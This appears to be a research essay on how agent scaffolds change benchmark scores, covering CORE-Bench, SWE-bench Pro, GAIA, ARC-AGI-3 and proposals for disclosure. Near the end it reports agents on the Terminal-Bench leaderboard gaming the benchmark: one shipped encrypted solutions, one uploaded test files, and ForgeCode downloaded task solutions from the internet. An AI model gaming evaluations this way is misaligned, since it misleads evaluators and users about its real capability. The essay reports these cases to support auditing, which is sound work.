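CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. It is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose team runs many models in standard scaffolds. In December 2025 the team reported, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code. Correcting some grading errors then raised the Claude Code score to 95%. The 42% predates those corrections, so it should be compared with the 78%.

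A gain of 36 points is far larger than any in the table above. Results for other Claude models were mixed. Claude Code raised Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%, but Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with it than with CORE-Agent.

The HAL team suggested that Anthropic might have tuned the 4.5 models to work much better with Claude Code. They also suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but now hindered stronger ones, in which case the gap would come mostly from a poor baseline. Neither idea easily explains why, among the older models, Sonnet 4 did better after the switch and Opus 4.1 did worse. METR's result favours the second explanation, since Opus 4.5 did about as well in ReAct, a very plain scaffold, as in Claude Code. But METR used different tasks, and neither team ran Opus 4.5 in ReAct on CORE-Bench, which would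 better test the two explanations.

### The two scores on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repair tasks from the company Scale AI, is another apparent exception. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in Scale's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. They cite this 9.5-point difference as evidence that scaffolds can matter more than models, because the scores of six leading models span only 4.9 points in Scale's scaffold.

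The lower figure, 45.9%, is Scale's own measurement, with a margin of 3.6 points either way. The higher figure, 55.4%, is less well sourced. Zhang and colleagues credit a leaderboard page run by Morph, a company that sells a code-search tool for agents. Morph's current list of Scale's results still includes the 45.9%, but its list of developers' self-reported scores has no entry for Opus 4.5. Quesma (2026) includes the 55.4% in an April chart and marks it as self-reported. The comparison is therefore between an independent test and a self-reported score, and nobody matched the conditions.

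Other runs of Opus 4.5 on this benchmark suggest that the first figure is low and the second is high. Augment Code, which sells a scaffold called Auggie, ran the model in three commercial products. *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*, a page on Wizwand's site of benchmark results, gives scores for two free scaffolds.

| Scaffold for Opus 4.5 | Score (%) | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 45.9 | Scale AI's leaderboard |
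| SWE-agent | 51.6 | Wizwand |
| mini-SWE-agent | 50.2 | Wizwand |
| Claude Code | 49.8 | Augment Code |
| Cursor | 50.2 | Augment Code |
| Auggie | 51.8 | Augment Code |
| Claude Code | 55.4 | Self-reported, in Quesma's chart |

Apart from the original pair, every score lies between 49.8% and 51.8%, and Claude Code's is the lowest of them. Augment Code had a commercial interest in ranking its own product first, and the results come from different teams using different settings. Even so, the table's two scores for SWE-agent differ by 5.7 points, which means that little of the 9.5-point gap can be attributed to Claude Code.

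OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex shows the same pattern. Morph lists it at 56.4% in OpenAI's scaffold and 41.0% in Scale's, a gap of 15.4 points. It scored 46.5% when Augment Code ran it in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which would make the gap 5.5 points. Augment Code competes with Codex and had no reason to maximize its score, so the real advantage may be between 5.5 and 15.4 points. Scale's settings also vary by model, with a limit of 50 turns for some and 250 for others.

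### How far any change of scaffold moves a score

Most studies of scaffolds don't include one built by the model's own developer. They can show how much a scaffold affects a model's performance, but not whether the developer has an advantage in building it.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found the largest effect in a planned experiment, a 28-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds for Opus 4.7 on the harder of two sets of questions. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that involve searching the web, reading files and combining several facts. Starace tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a simple ReAct loop, a scaffold with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and one that writes a complete plan before carrying it out.

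That number depends on how one counts the many runs broken by a software fault, which mostly affected Anthropic's models in the two more elaborate scaffolds. Starace's main analysis counts those runs as wrong answers, which gives a gap of 14 points for Opus 4.7. Leaving them out raises the gap to 28. Some of the gap may also come from differences in tools, since ReAct had a full web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace also switched off the models' private reasoning to save money, which may have made written planning more useful than usual.

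Starace's results don't support his prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. In the main analysis of the harder questions, the gap was 20 points for Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic's smallest model in the test), 10 for Sonnet 4.6 and 14 for Opus 4.7. It was 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

In programming, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found much smaller differences in accuracy. It tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks in three open scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands). Depending on the scaffold, Qwen solved 48% to 50% of the tasks and MiniMax 38% to 46%. Each task counts for two percentage points, and the confidence intervals for all but the largest gap include zero by a wide margin.

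Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used around 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with both models (1.15 million against 28,000 with Qwen). They think the ratio is sound, but the Goose figure looks doubtful. It works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a scaffold that has to send its instructions and a growing history to the model each time. Goose reports only a total, which may leave out input that the other scaffolds count. Providers also store much of the repeated input and charge less to read it again, so using 40 times as many tokens need not cost 40 times as much.

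Liu and Han calculated costs from each provider's prices and found smaller ratios. The most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8% more with Opus 5.5 on the hardest repairs. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends only 800. But mini-SWE-agent isn't always cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and the extra steps cancelled the saving.

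Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for a broader pattern in the HAL results, which cover 18 models on several kinds of task. They fitted a regression of the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_b + c\,\ln(\text{price}) + \text{error}$$

where $p$ is the share of tasks solved, $a_b$ is a constant for each benchmark and the price is what the run cost. This accounted for about half of the variation in scores (an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.519). They then added either a constant for each model or a constant for each scaffold, and the scaffold constants improved the fit more.

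Two features of this analysis exaggerate the importance of scaffolds relative to models. Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so a scaffold's constant has to fit only that benchmark's results, while a model's constant has to fit the results from all the benchmarks. The price term also absorbs some of the difference between models, because better models tend to cost more.

In the most extreme cases, a scaffold built for a particular benchmark matched the accuracy of HAL's general-purpose scaffold at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this saving to two years of the usual decline in the price of running AI models. The choice of scaffold also changed which models looked best. On GAIA, two models picked at random ranked in the same order under both scaffolds only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Rankings on SciCode, a scientific programming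 benchmark, were much more stable.

Nearly all these comparisons are between one general-purpose scaffold and scaffolds built for a single benchmark, which may work badly elsewhere. The paper acknowledges this, and also that its data can't separate the effects of a scaffold's different parts. Claude Code stands out in the analysis, but that result comes from CORE-Bench and is the same one the HAL team reported, so it isn't independent evidence.

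A simple scaffold can also do nearly as well as an elaborate one. The following scores from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* compare mini-SWE-agent, which has roughly 100 lines of code, with the much larger OpenHands and SWE-agent.

| Tasks solved (%) | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.4 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
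| MiniMax-M2.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 74.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.4 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 71.1 | 71.3 | 70.6 |

OpenHands beats mini-SWE-agent by 1.2 points or less with four of the five models, and by 6.2 points with Sonnet 4.5. Liu and Han cite a similar finding by Fan and colleagues that capable models did as well on this benchmark with shell commands alone as with a fuller set of tools, and at lower cost.

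### Why the results disagree

How much a scaffold appears to raise performance depends heavily on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues point to HAL results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. Any competent scaffold would look excellent against a baseline that weak. Connecting a scaffold poorly to the benchmark can lower scores even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Native scaffolds gain little over METR's ReAct and mini-SWE-agent, which are simple but work properly.

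The effect of a scaffold also depends on the type of task. Most of the near-zero results come from software repair, where the agent needs only a shell to read files, edit them and run tests. GAIA requires web research, and CORE-Bench requires the agent to install and run someone else's code, so the scaffold's design can affect the results more.

METR also notes that programmers mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking on the work and answering questions, whereas its tests ran without a human. GPT-5 often ended a run in Codex by offering to do more work, though no user was there to reply. In one Claude Code run, the last step of Opus 4.5's plan showed that its solution was poor, but the model submitted it anyway. A person watching might well have intervened in both cases. Claude Code and Codex could therefore be better than ReAct for interactive use and still show no advantage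 in an autonomous test.

Scaffolds matter more when budgets are tight. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to a context window of 20,480 tokens and 480 seconds per task, then compared two versions of the same scaffold. One kept the full conversation history. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent stalled or repeated itself. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. The same change also helped three other models without any adjustment, which suggests that the second version is better in general, not just suited to one model. The change would help less with a window many times larger.

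Some of the disagreement is noise. Liu and Han repeated many of their runs with nothing changed, which few other teams have done. On the 45 hardest repairs, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, as did switching scaffolds. Switching models changed 26%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, which would have looked like a statistically significant scaffold effect if they had stopped after that run.

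They calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a single run of each scaffold detects a difference of 5 points four times in five. Vats and Golev's 50 tasks and Arjmandi's 80 are therefore too few to rule out a native advantage of several points. One also can't learn much from which tasks each scaffold solves. *Pairing Matters* (2026), a study of six scaffolds, found that GLM-4.7-Flash solved 62 tasks with at least one scaffold but only 15 with all six. Some of that variation would probably appear even if the researchers ran a single scaffold six times.

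### A good scaffold or a native one

Liu and Han found some large effects that were specific to a model, but they came from ordinary faults in outside scaffolds. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply is cut off at the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest repairs, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set. Neither model's developer made any of these scaffolds.

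Their figures also allow a rough version of the previous section's test, which compares one model's gain from a scaffold with other models' gains. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.0 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent. The other three models tested on the larger set of tasks, two from Qwen and one from DeepSeek, scored an average of 0.5 points lower in Claude Code. Claude Code therefore raised Opus 5.5's score by about 2.5 points relative to the others.

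Some of those 2.5 points may have nothing to do with training. Claude Code had to reach the other developers' models through a compatibility layer, which could have held them back, and the gains from Claude Code varied among the four models by little more than chance would produce. The result also depends on the outside scaffold. Compared with OpenCode, Claude Code raised Opus 5.5's score by 1.8 points and the other three models' scores by an average of 3.5. Most of that average comes from Qwen3.8-27B and its broken-off replies. Without that model, Opus 5.5 gained about half a point more from Claude Code than the other two did.

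## What a benchmark score measures when scaffolds differ

On software repair, the developer's own scaffold usually changed a model's score by a few points. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, the same model's scores under two scaffolds differed by at least 35 points at every setting tested. The model's developer and the benchmark's makers have argued in public about which scaffold gives the right score, and the answer depends on what the score is for.

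The ARC Prize foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. An agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can make a handful of moves, such as stepping in one of four directions or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which have six to ten levels each. ARC Prize withholds other games as a "Semi-Private" set and uses them for its verified scores.

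The scoring rewards efficiency as well as completion. Let $h_l$ be the number of actions a typical person needed on level $l$, and $a_l$ the number the agent used. For a game with $n$ levels,

$$S_l = \min\!\left(\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right), \qquad \text{game score} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{n(n+1)/2}$$

An unsolved level scores zero, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed. An agent that solves a level in twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit for it. In a six-level game the first level is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21, so an agent that solves only the first level earns less than 5%. The later levels carry the most weight and come when the history is longest, so an agent that has forgotten what it learned will do badly on them.

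### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test. The low score surprised OpenAI because the same model had beaten commercial video games with other scaffolds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traces much of the poor performance to two features of the official scaffold.

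The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. If the model worked out on its twelfth move that stepping on a blue tile opens a door, on its thirteenth it had only the record of its moves and any short notes beside them, and had to interpret the game again. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model eventually lost the record of stepping on the tile as well.

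OpenAI reran the public games through its own interface, this time retaining the reasoning and using compaction instead of the cut-off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It used about a sixth of the output tokens, largely because the model no longer had to work out the game again before each move. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

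OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex, so the low official score looks like an example of the dependence on retained reasoning described earlier. But OpenAI changed both settings together and reported only their combined effect, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also ran the test itself, on its own model, using games that anyone can study.

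ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked some newer features. ARC Prize's point about fairness is reasonable, because a score of 38.3% with OpenAI's preferred settings can't be fairly compared with another company's score obtained without that company's preferred settings.

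### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and lets it carry forward the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs on the Semi-Private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

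| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

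The often-quoted gap of 37.2 points is between 62.7% and 99.9%, the best score in each column, but the first was measured at maximum effort and the second at high effort. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so the effect of the harness is 35.9 points. At high effort, they are 54.8% and 99.9%, so the effect is 45.1 points.

Scores vary with effort level by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only three in the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter scores are so close to 100% that they no longer distinguish the effort levels, and they couldn't distinguish Astra from a better model either. Scores in the Standard harness can still show both differences.

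In the bottom two rows, Astra unexpectedly did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, while a model at low effort reasons privately and that reasoning is then lost. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation. The "none" row also suggests that retained reasoning doesn't explain all of the Provider Adapter's advantage. If that setting does switch private reasoning off, the adapter had little or none to retain, yet it still raised the score by 61.5 points.

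Many readers first saw Astra's 99.9% in a misleading comparison. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain and didn't come from a better scaffold. The launch draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, but the published post gave 99.99%.

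### Which part of the scaffold made the difference

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, studied the gap with a different model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four of the games. The Provider Adapter scored 63 points higher than the Standard harness. Lencevicius then changed one component at a time to find what caused the difference.

The Standard harness includes a sentence inviting the model to restate any information to carry forward. Lencevicius kept that sentence but replaced the cut-off of old history with a summary written by the model. This recovered 86% of the gap, about 54 points, without returning any private reasoning to the model. A summary without the invitation recovered 43%, and adding the model's earlier reasoning to that version recovered the remaining 57%. Notes and retained reasoning seem to serve much the same purpose, so a model with a good summary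 and a prompt to take notes may lose fairly little performance when a customer can't carry its reasoning forward.

These shares are rough because Lencevicius counted one run per game in each configuration, and the share for retained reasoning depends on a single run. They may not hold for Astra.

A more controlled experiment in the same paper shows when losing history matters. A model saw a fact early in an artificial task and needed it much later to choose among ten options. With the full history in view, OpenAI's small gpt-6-luna model chose correctly in all 200 episodes. With the old history cut off, it looked the fact up again when it could and still succeeded in all 200. When it couldn't look the fact up, it succeeded in 15 (7.5%), close to what guessing would give. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 200 times when it could look the fact up and never when it couldn't. Inviting gpt-6-luna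 to take notes raised its success rate only to 28.5%, mostly because its notes usually left out the fact it would need.

This may be why scaffolds mattered so much less for software repair. A coding agent that forgets what a file contains can reopen it, but a model playing ARC-AGI-3 can't see an earlier screen again unless something recorded it. Even a record of every screen wouldn't include the rules the model had inferred.

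The experiment also suggests why the Provider Adapter was cheaper. Providers give a large discount on input that repeats the previous request exactly. Cutting the oldest messages changes the start of each request and loses the discount. For gpt-6-luna, the shortened history used fewer tokens than the full one but cost about three to four times as much.

### Near-perfect scores for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has an even wider range of reported scores than Astra. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a verified score of 30.16% on the Semi-Private games. ARC Prize had little time before the launch, so it tested the model only at high effort. Two companies then reported almost perfect scores for the same model in their own scaffolds.

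NVIDIA ran Opus 5 in AVO, an agent it had built to speed up programs for its own chips. AVO stores what it learns outside the model's context, and a supervisor steps in when progress stalls. AVO solved all 183 levels of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in 6,624 actions, scoring 100%. NVIDIA states that the games were the public ones, and an editor's note says it reworded the post to make that clearer. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports almost the same score with an open-source toolkit. That post doesn't name the set of games, but it mentions 25, the same number as in the public set.

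Both posts compare their result with the 30.16%, although the two scores come from different sets of games. NVIDIA's subtitle presents AVO as raising Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%", but in the text below, NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the effort setting and much else differed too. Strands Agents gives no such warning and treats the difference as a sign of how much intelligence goes unused without a good scaffold.

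ARC Prize's tests on the public games give a better baseline. After ARC Prize tested Opus 5, The Decoder reported that models had solved six of the 25 public games in the official scaffold, and that Opus 5 was the first to solve five of those. Opus 5 had therefore solved five or six games in that scaffold, compared with all 25 in AVO. The outside scaffolds clearly helped a lot on the same games, even if different effort settings account for part of the gain.

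It is less certain how much of that help would carry over to unseen games. Anyone can play the public games while designing a scaffold for them, and both of these scaffolds borrowed from earlier ones that other teams had developed on the same 25 games. A score on public games can therefore include much that people had already worked out. In an extreme case on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, the foundation's own entry, the "Human Intelligence Harness", scored 95.3% on the public games and is described as having "maximum human intelligence built into" it.

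The Strands scaffold builds on PRO-LONG, for which there is better evidence. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary coding agent (Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's) and adds a log of every action and every resulting screen. The agent searches the log with standard commands or writes short programs to analyse it, rather than reading it all. In one game, the agent wrote a program that replayed all its past moves through its own simulation of the game and checked the predicted screens against the recorded ones.

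With a limit of 500 actions per game, adding the log to a coding agent raised its public-set scores by 15.7 to 21.0 points across three models. The agent without the log was a strong baseline, because it already saved many notes and old screens in files. This comparison also gives the cleanest estimate of what one component adds, because the games, the model and the rest of the scaffold stayed the same. In the terms of Lencevicius's experiment, the log turns facts the agent could never see again into facts it can look up.

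Fox and colleagues also report 97.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5 with a larger allowance of actions, taking the better of two runs. An agent that solves a particular game half the time has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in two runs, so such scores aren't comparable with scores from a single run.

The Duke University team behind PRO-LONG had worked with ARC Prize before the launch. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes an early version of the team's scaffold that solved all three games that were public at the time, in about as many actions as people needed. ARC Prize therefore already had evidence in March that the right scaffold could make a large difference, but still chose a plain one for its official scores.

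### What the case implies for private scaffolds

OpenAI's customers had access to everything that mattered behind the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, so the gap doesn't measure what customers lose when a developer keeps its scaffold private. According to TNW, the Provider Adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, and OpenAI's July post urged API customers to switch both settings on. A customer who did so would have had the full benefit on launch day, while one who kept an older scaffold would have had a much worse agent and might have blamed the model.

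However, the customer couldn't see inside those features. ARC Prize could pass the retained reasoning back to the model at each step but couldn't read it, and describes it as an "opaque reasoning state (which we don't see)". Its public record of a run therefore contains Astra's moves and visible notes but not the reasoning that connected them. The benefit also depends on OpenAI continuing to offer the feature.

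PRO-LONG, AVO and Strands reached high scores by storing the history outside the model and giving the model tools to search it, so they don't need to read the developer's opaque state. Withholding the official memory features would therefore probably have slowed outsiders on this benchmark without stopping them, because they would have had to build something more elaborate than a call to an API setting. The published results cover only the public games.

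### Three things a score can measure

The organizations that quoted these scores had different aims. ARC Prize wanted to compare models under equal conditions, NVIDIA wanted to find the best performance it could get, and OpenAI argued for testing models as people use them. All three aims are legitimate, but each needs a different test.

As before, $\text{score}(m,s)$ is the score of model $m$ in scaffold $s$. Let $N$ be a set of neutral scaffolds, $A$ the set of all scaffolds available to the tester, and $s_m$ the scaffold in which customers use model $m$.

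| What the tester wants to know | Quantity | Test design |
|---|---|---|
| How models compare under equal conditions | Average of $\text{score}(m,s)$ over $s$ in $N$ | Run every model in the same neutral scaffolds, with the same limits |
| The best performance a model can reach | Maximum of $\text{score}(m,s)$ over $s$ in $A$ | Search widely, including native and purpose-built scaffolds, and report the effort spent |
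| How well a deployed system works | $\text{score}(m,s_m)$ | Test the product with the settings, tools and limits that customers get |

The Standard harness belongs in the first row and AVO in the second. The Provider Adapter falls between the second and third rows because it uses features from OpenAI's products but leaves out Codex's tools.

A private scaffold creates a different problem in each row. In the first, it can't serve as the neutral scaffold, because a tester would have to run rival models in it. In the second, outsiders have fewer scaffolds to try than the developer does, so their best score is only a lower limit on what the developer can reach. This difference, called the elicitation gap, matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities. The third row causes the least trouble, because a tester can score the results without seeing the code if customers can send tasks to the private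 scaffold. But the score then measures the whole product, and is weak evidence of what a customer would get from the model through bare API access.

The highest of several noisy scores also tends to overstate how well the system would do on a repeat run, and the bias grows with the number of attempts. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW, call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves. Searching for the best configuration is fine as long as the tester then scores that configuration on fresh tasks.

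OpenAI objected that the Standard harness's uniform interface can suit some models and not others. Discarding private reasoning does more harm to a model trained to keep it, so a comparison under identical conditions partly measures how developers trained their models. ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. It believes a future artificial general intelligence should manage under those conditions. This is a defensible test of general ability, and Astra's jump from its predecessor's 7.8% suggests that models can improve at it, but it isn't a good guide for a customer choosing between products.

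A neutral scaffold can also do too much of the task. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which an agent had to download trade records from an unreliable data service and clean them. The standard scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result automatically, which left the model almost nothing to decide. Two leading models both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring rules also gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. When the team left those decisions to the models and checked the records against the true data, eight models that had been indistinguishable scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

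Neither the new scoring nor the plainer scaffold worked alone. With the new scoring and the old scaffold, all the models still tied, because the scaffold was still doing the task for them. The plainer scaffold required the weakest models to also copy out the full set of records, so a score of zero may reflect a failure at copying. The team proposes stating, with every score, which decisions the scaffold makes and which it leaves to the model.

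### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

A benchmark can be useful for comparing models even if the scaffold changes every score, so long as the models stay in the same order. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measure this with a statistic they call inter-scaffold reliability. It estimates how closely the same models' results on the same tasks would agree under two scaffolds drawn at random from the kind people use. A value of 1 means that comparisons between the models agree completely under both scaffolds, and a value near 0 means they hardly agree.

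For a test with $n$ tasks, the definition is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n + \sigma_{MA}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, and $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is the variance that arises because different tasks are hard for different models. $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance of the model–scaffold interaction, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance, including chance. With very many tasks, the formula reduces to $\sigma_M^2/(\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2)$. Suppose the variance between models is 4 and the interaction variance is 1. The reliability is then 0.8, but it falls to 0.2 if the two values are swapped. A scaffold that helps every model equally has no effect on $\rho$, because it doesn't change their ranking.

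Hardy and colleagues estimated $\rho$ for the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, using nearly 30,000 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. The lowest value was 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The highest was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, with an interval from 0.631 to 0.947. The intervals don't overlap, so scaffolds probably disturb rankings much more on some benchmarks than on others. Both intervals are wide because the data include only two scaffolds for Online-Mind2Web and three for CORE-Bench Hard.

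The figure for CORE-Bench is high, even though Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score there by 36 points, because the estimate covers 34 models with a wide range of ability, and a strong model usually beats a weak one in any competent scaffold. Among a few leading models with similar scores, $\sigma_M^2$ would be smaller and the same interactions could easily change the order. Hardy and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating reliability whenever the set of competitors changes.

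They also found that the leaderboard ranks fixed pairings of model and scaffold with reliabilities from 0.935 to 0.994, but ranks the models themselves with reliabilities from 0.148 to 0.841. The same results can therefore be excellent for choosing an agent but poor for judging which company has the better model.

Adding tasks barely helps with the second question. If a test uses $k$ scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, its reliability for ranking models can't exceed

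$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/k}$$

Hardy and colleagues calculate that adding infinitely many tasks to Online-Mind2Web would raise the figure only from 0.148 to 0.153. Adding scaffolds helps much more. In the invented example with a reliability of 0.2, one scaffold gives a ceiling of 0.2, four give 0.5 and sixteen give 0.8. Each private scaffold that a developer withholds from such a comparison leaves fewer to average over, and the withheld ones may be those to which models have adapted most closely.

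### Proposals for disclosure

Zhang and colleagues, whose position paper set the two SWE-bench Pro scores for Opus 4.5 side by side, argue that nobody should compare models on long tasks without disclosing the scaffold. They accept either of two designs. Testers can run every model in one specified scaffold, or they can vary both the models and the scaffolds, then report how much of the variation in scores comes from each and how often two models swap rank.

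Their case rests on the claim that, among leading models, the scaffold often accounts for at least as much variation in scores as the model. Hardy and colleagues' data neither confirm nor refute this. When they pooled the nine benchmarks, the probability that models varied more than scaffolds was about 50%. They put the probability at 84% that switching scaffolds changes which tasks an agent solves more than switching models does. Disclosure would be worthwhile even if the claim were somewhat exaggerated, because readers can't tell in advance which benchmarks are sensitive to the scaffold.

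A useful disclosure has to include more than the scaffold's name. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to a neutral scaffold lowered its score by up to 29.9 points, but a longer time limit for each task closed the gap. A report that named both scaffolds but omitted the time limit would have hidden the cause. The audit also found faults in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents.

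Disclosure also guards against scaffolds that supply the answers. Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard accepts complete agents, and its *Leaderboard integrity update* lists several whose scores the organisers couldn't trust. OB-1, an agent from the company OpenBlock, contained encrypted solutions. OpenBlock apologised publicly after the agent's removal. Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's test files during setup, which its makers called an accident. ForgeCode began its runs by writing itself a file of guidance, and in several runs it downloaded the task's solution from the internet and put it in that file. The organisers changed the scores of those runs to zero.

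These faults belong to the scaffold, but the leaderboard would have shown the scores beside a model's name. Terminal-Bench now requires a full record of every successful run, and an AI judge searches the records for shortcuts. The US standards agency NIST recommends something similar and suggests that evaluators share transcripts or configuration details. It cites SWE-bench, where public logs let outsiders check how a loophole in the code history had affected past results.

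A record of what an agent did would probably expose ForgeCode's downloads, because each download was an action. For OB-1, the record might show a correct solution appearing after suspiciously little investigation, but it wouldn't show where the solution came from. Someone would have to examine the program to find that out, which outsiders can't do when the scaffold is private.

Developers who use private scaffolds honestly can reasonably object to these demands, because a full record includes the tool calls and often the instructions, which are some of the details a competitor would need to copy the scaffold. They could let an independent reviewer inspect the code and records in confidence, though readers would then have to trust the reviewer. A tester can also use unpublished tasks, so that the scaffold can't already contain the answers. But if the scaffold runs on the developer's machines,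 the tasks are no longer secret from the developer after the first test. Records that contain opaque state are incomplete even when the developer hands over everything a customer can see.

Much of the confusion over ARC-AGI-3 came from scores reported without stating which set of games was used, the effort level, whether the scaffold retained reasoning, what it did with old history and how many attempts counted. A developer can disclose all of this while keeping its code and prompts private. ARC Prize has said it will publish both harnesses' results side by side with the conditions marked. After OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post for Astra, including scores for other models, Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

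## Technical ways to sell access and keep the scaffold hidden

A developer can sell the use of a scaffold through an API and keep its code private, as long as the scaffold runs on the developer's own machines. A commenter in the forum thread on staged release asked whether this was possible but left the question open. But the files and tools an agent needs are often on the customer's machines, and customers can examine a scaffold much more easily if it runs there too.

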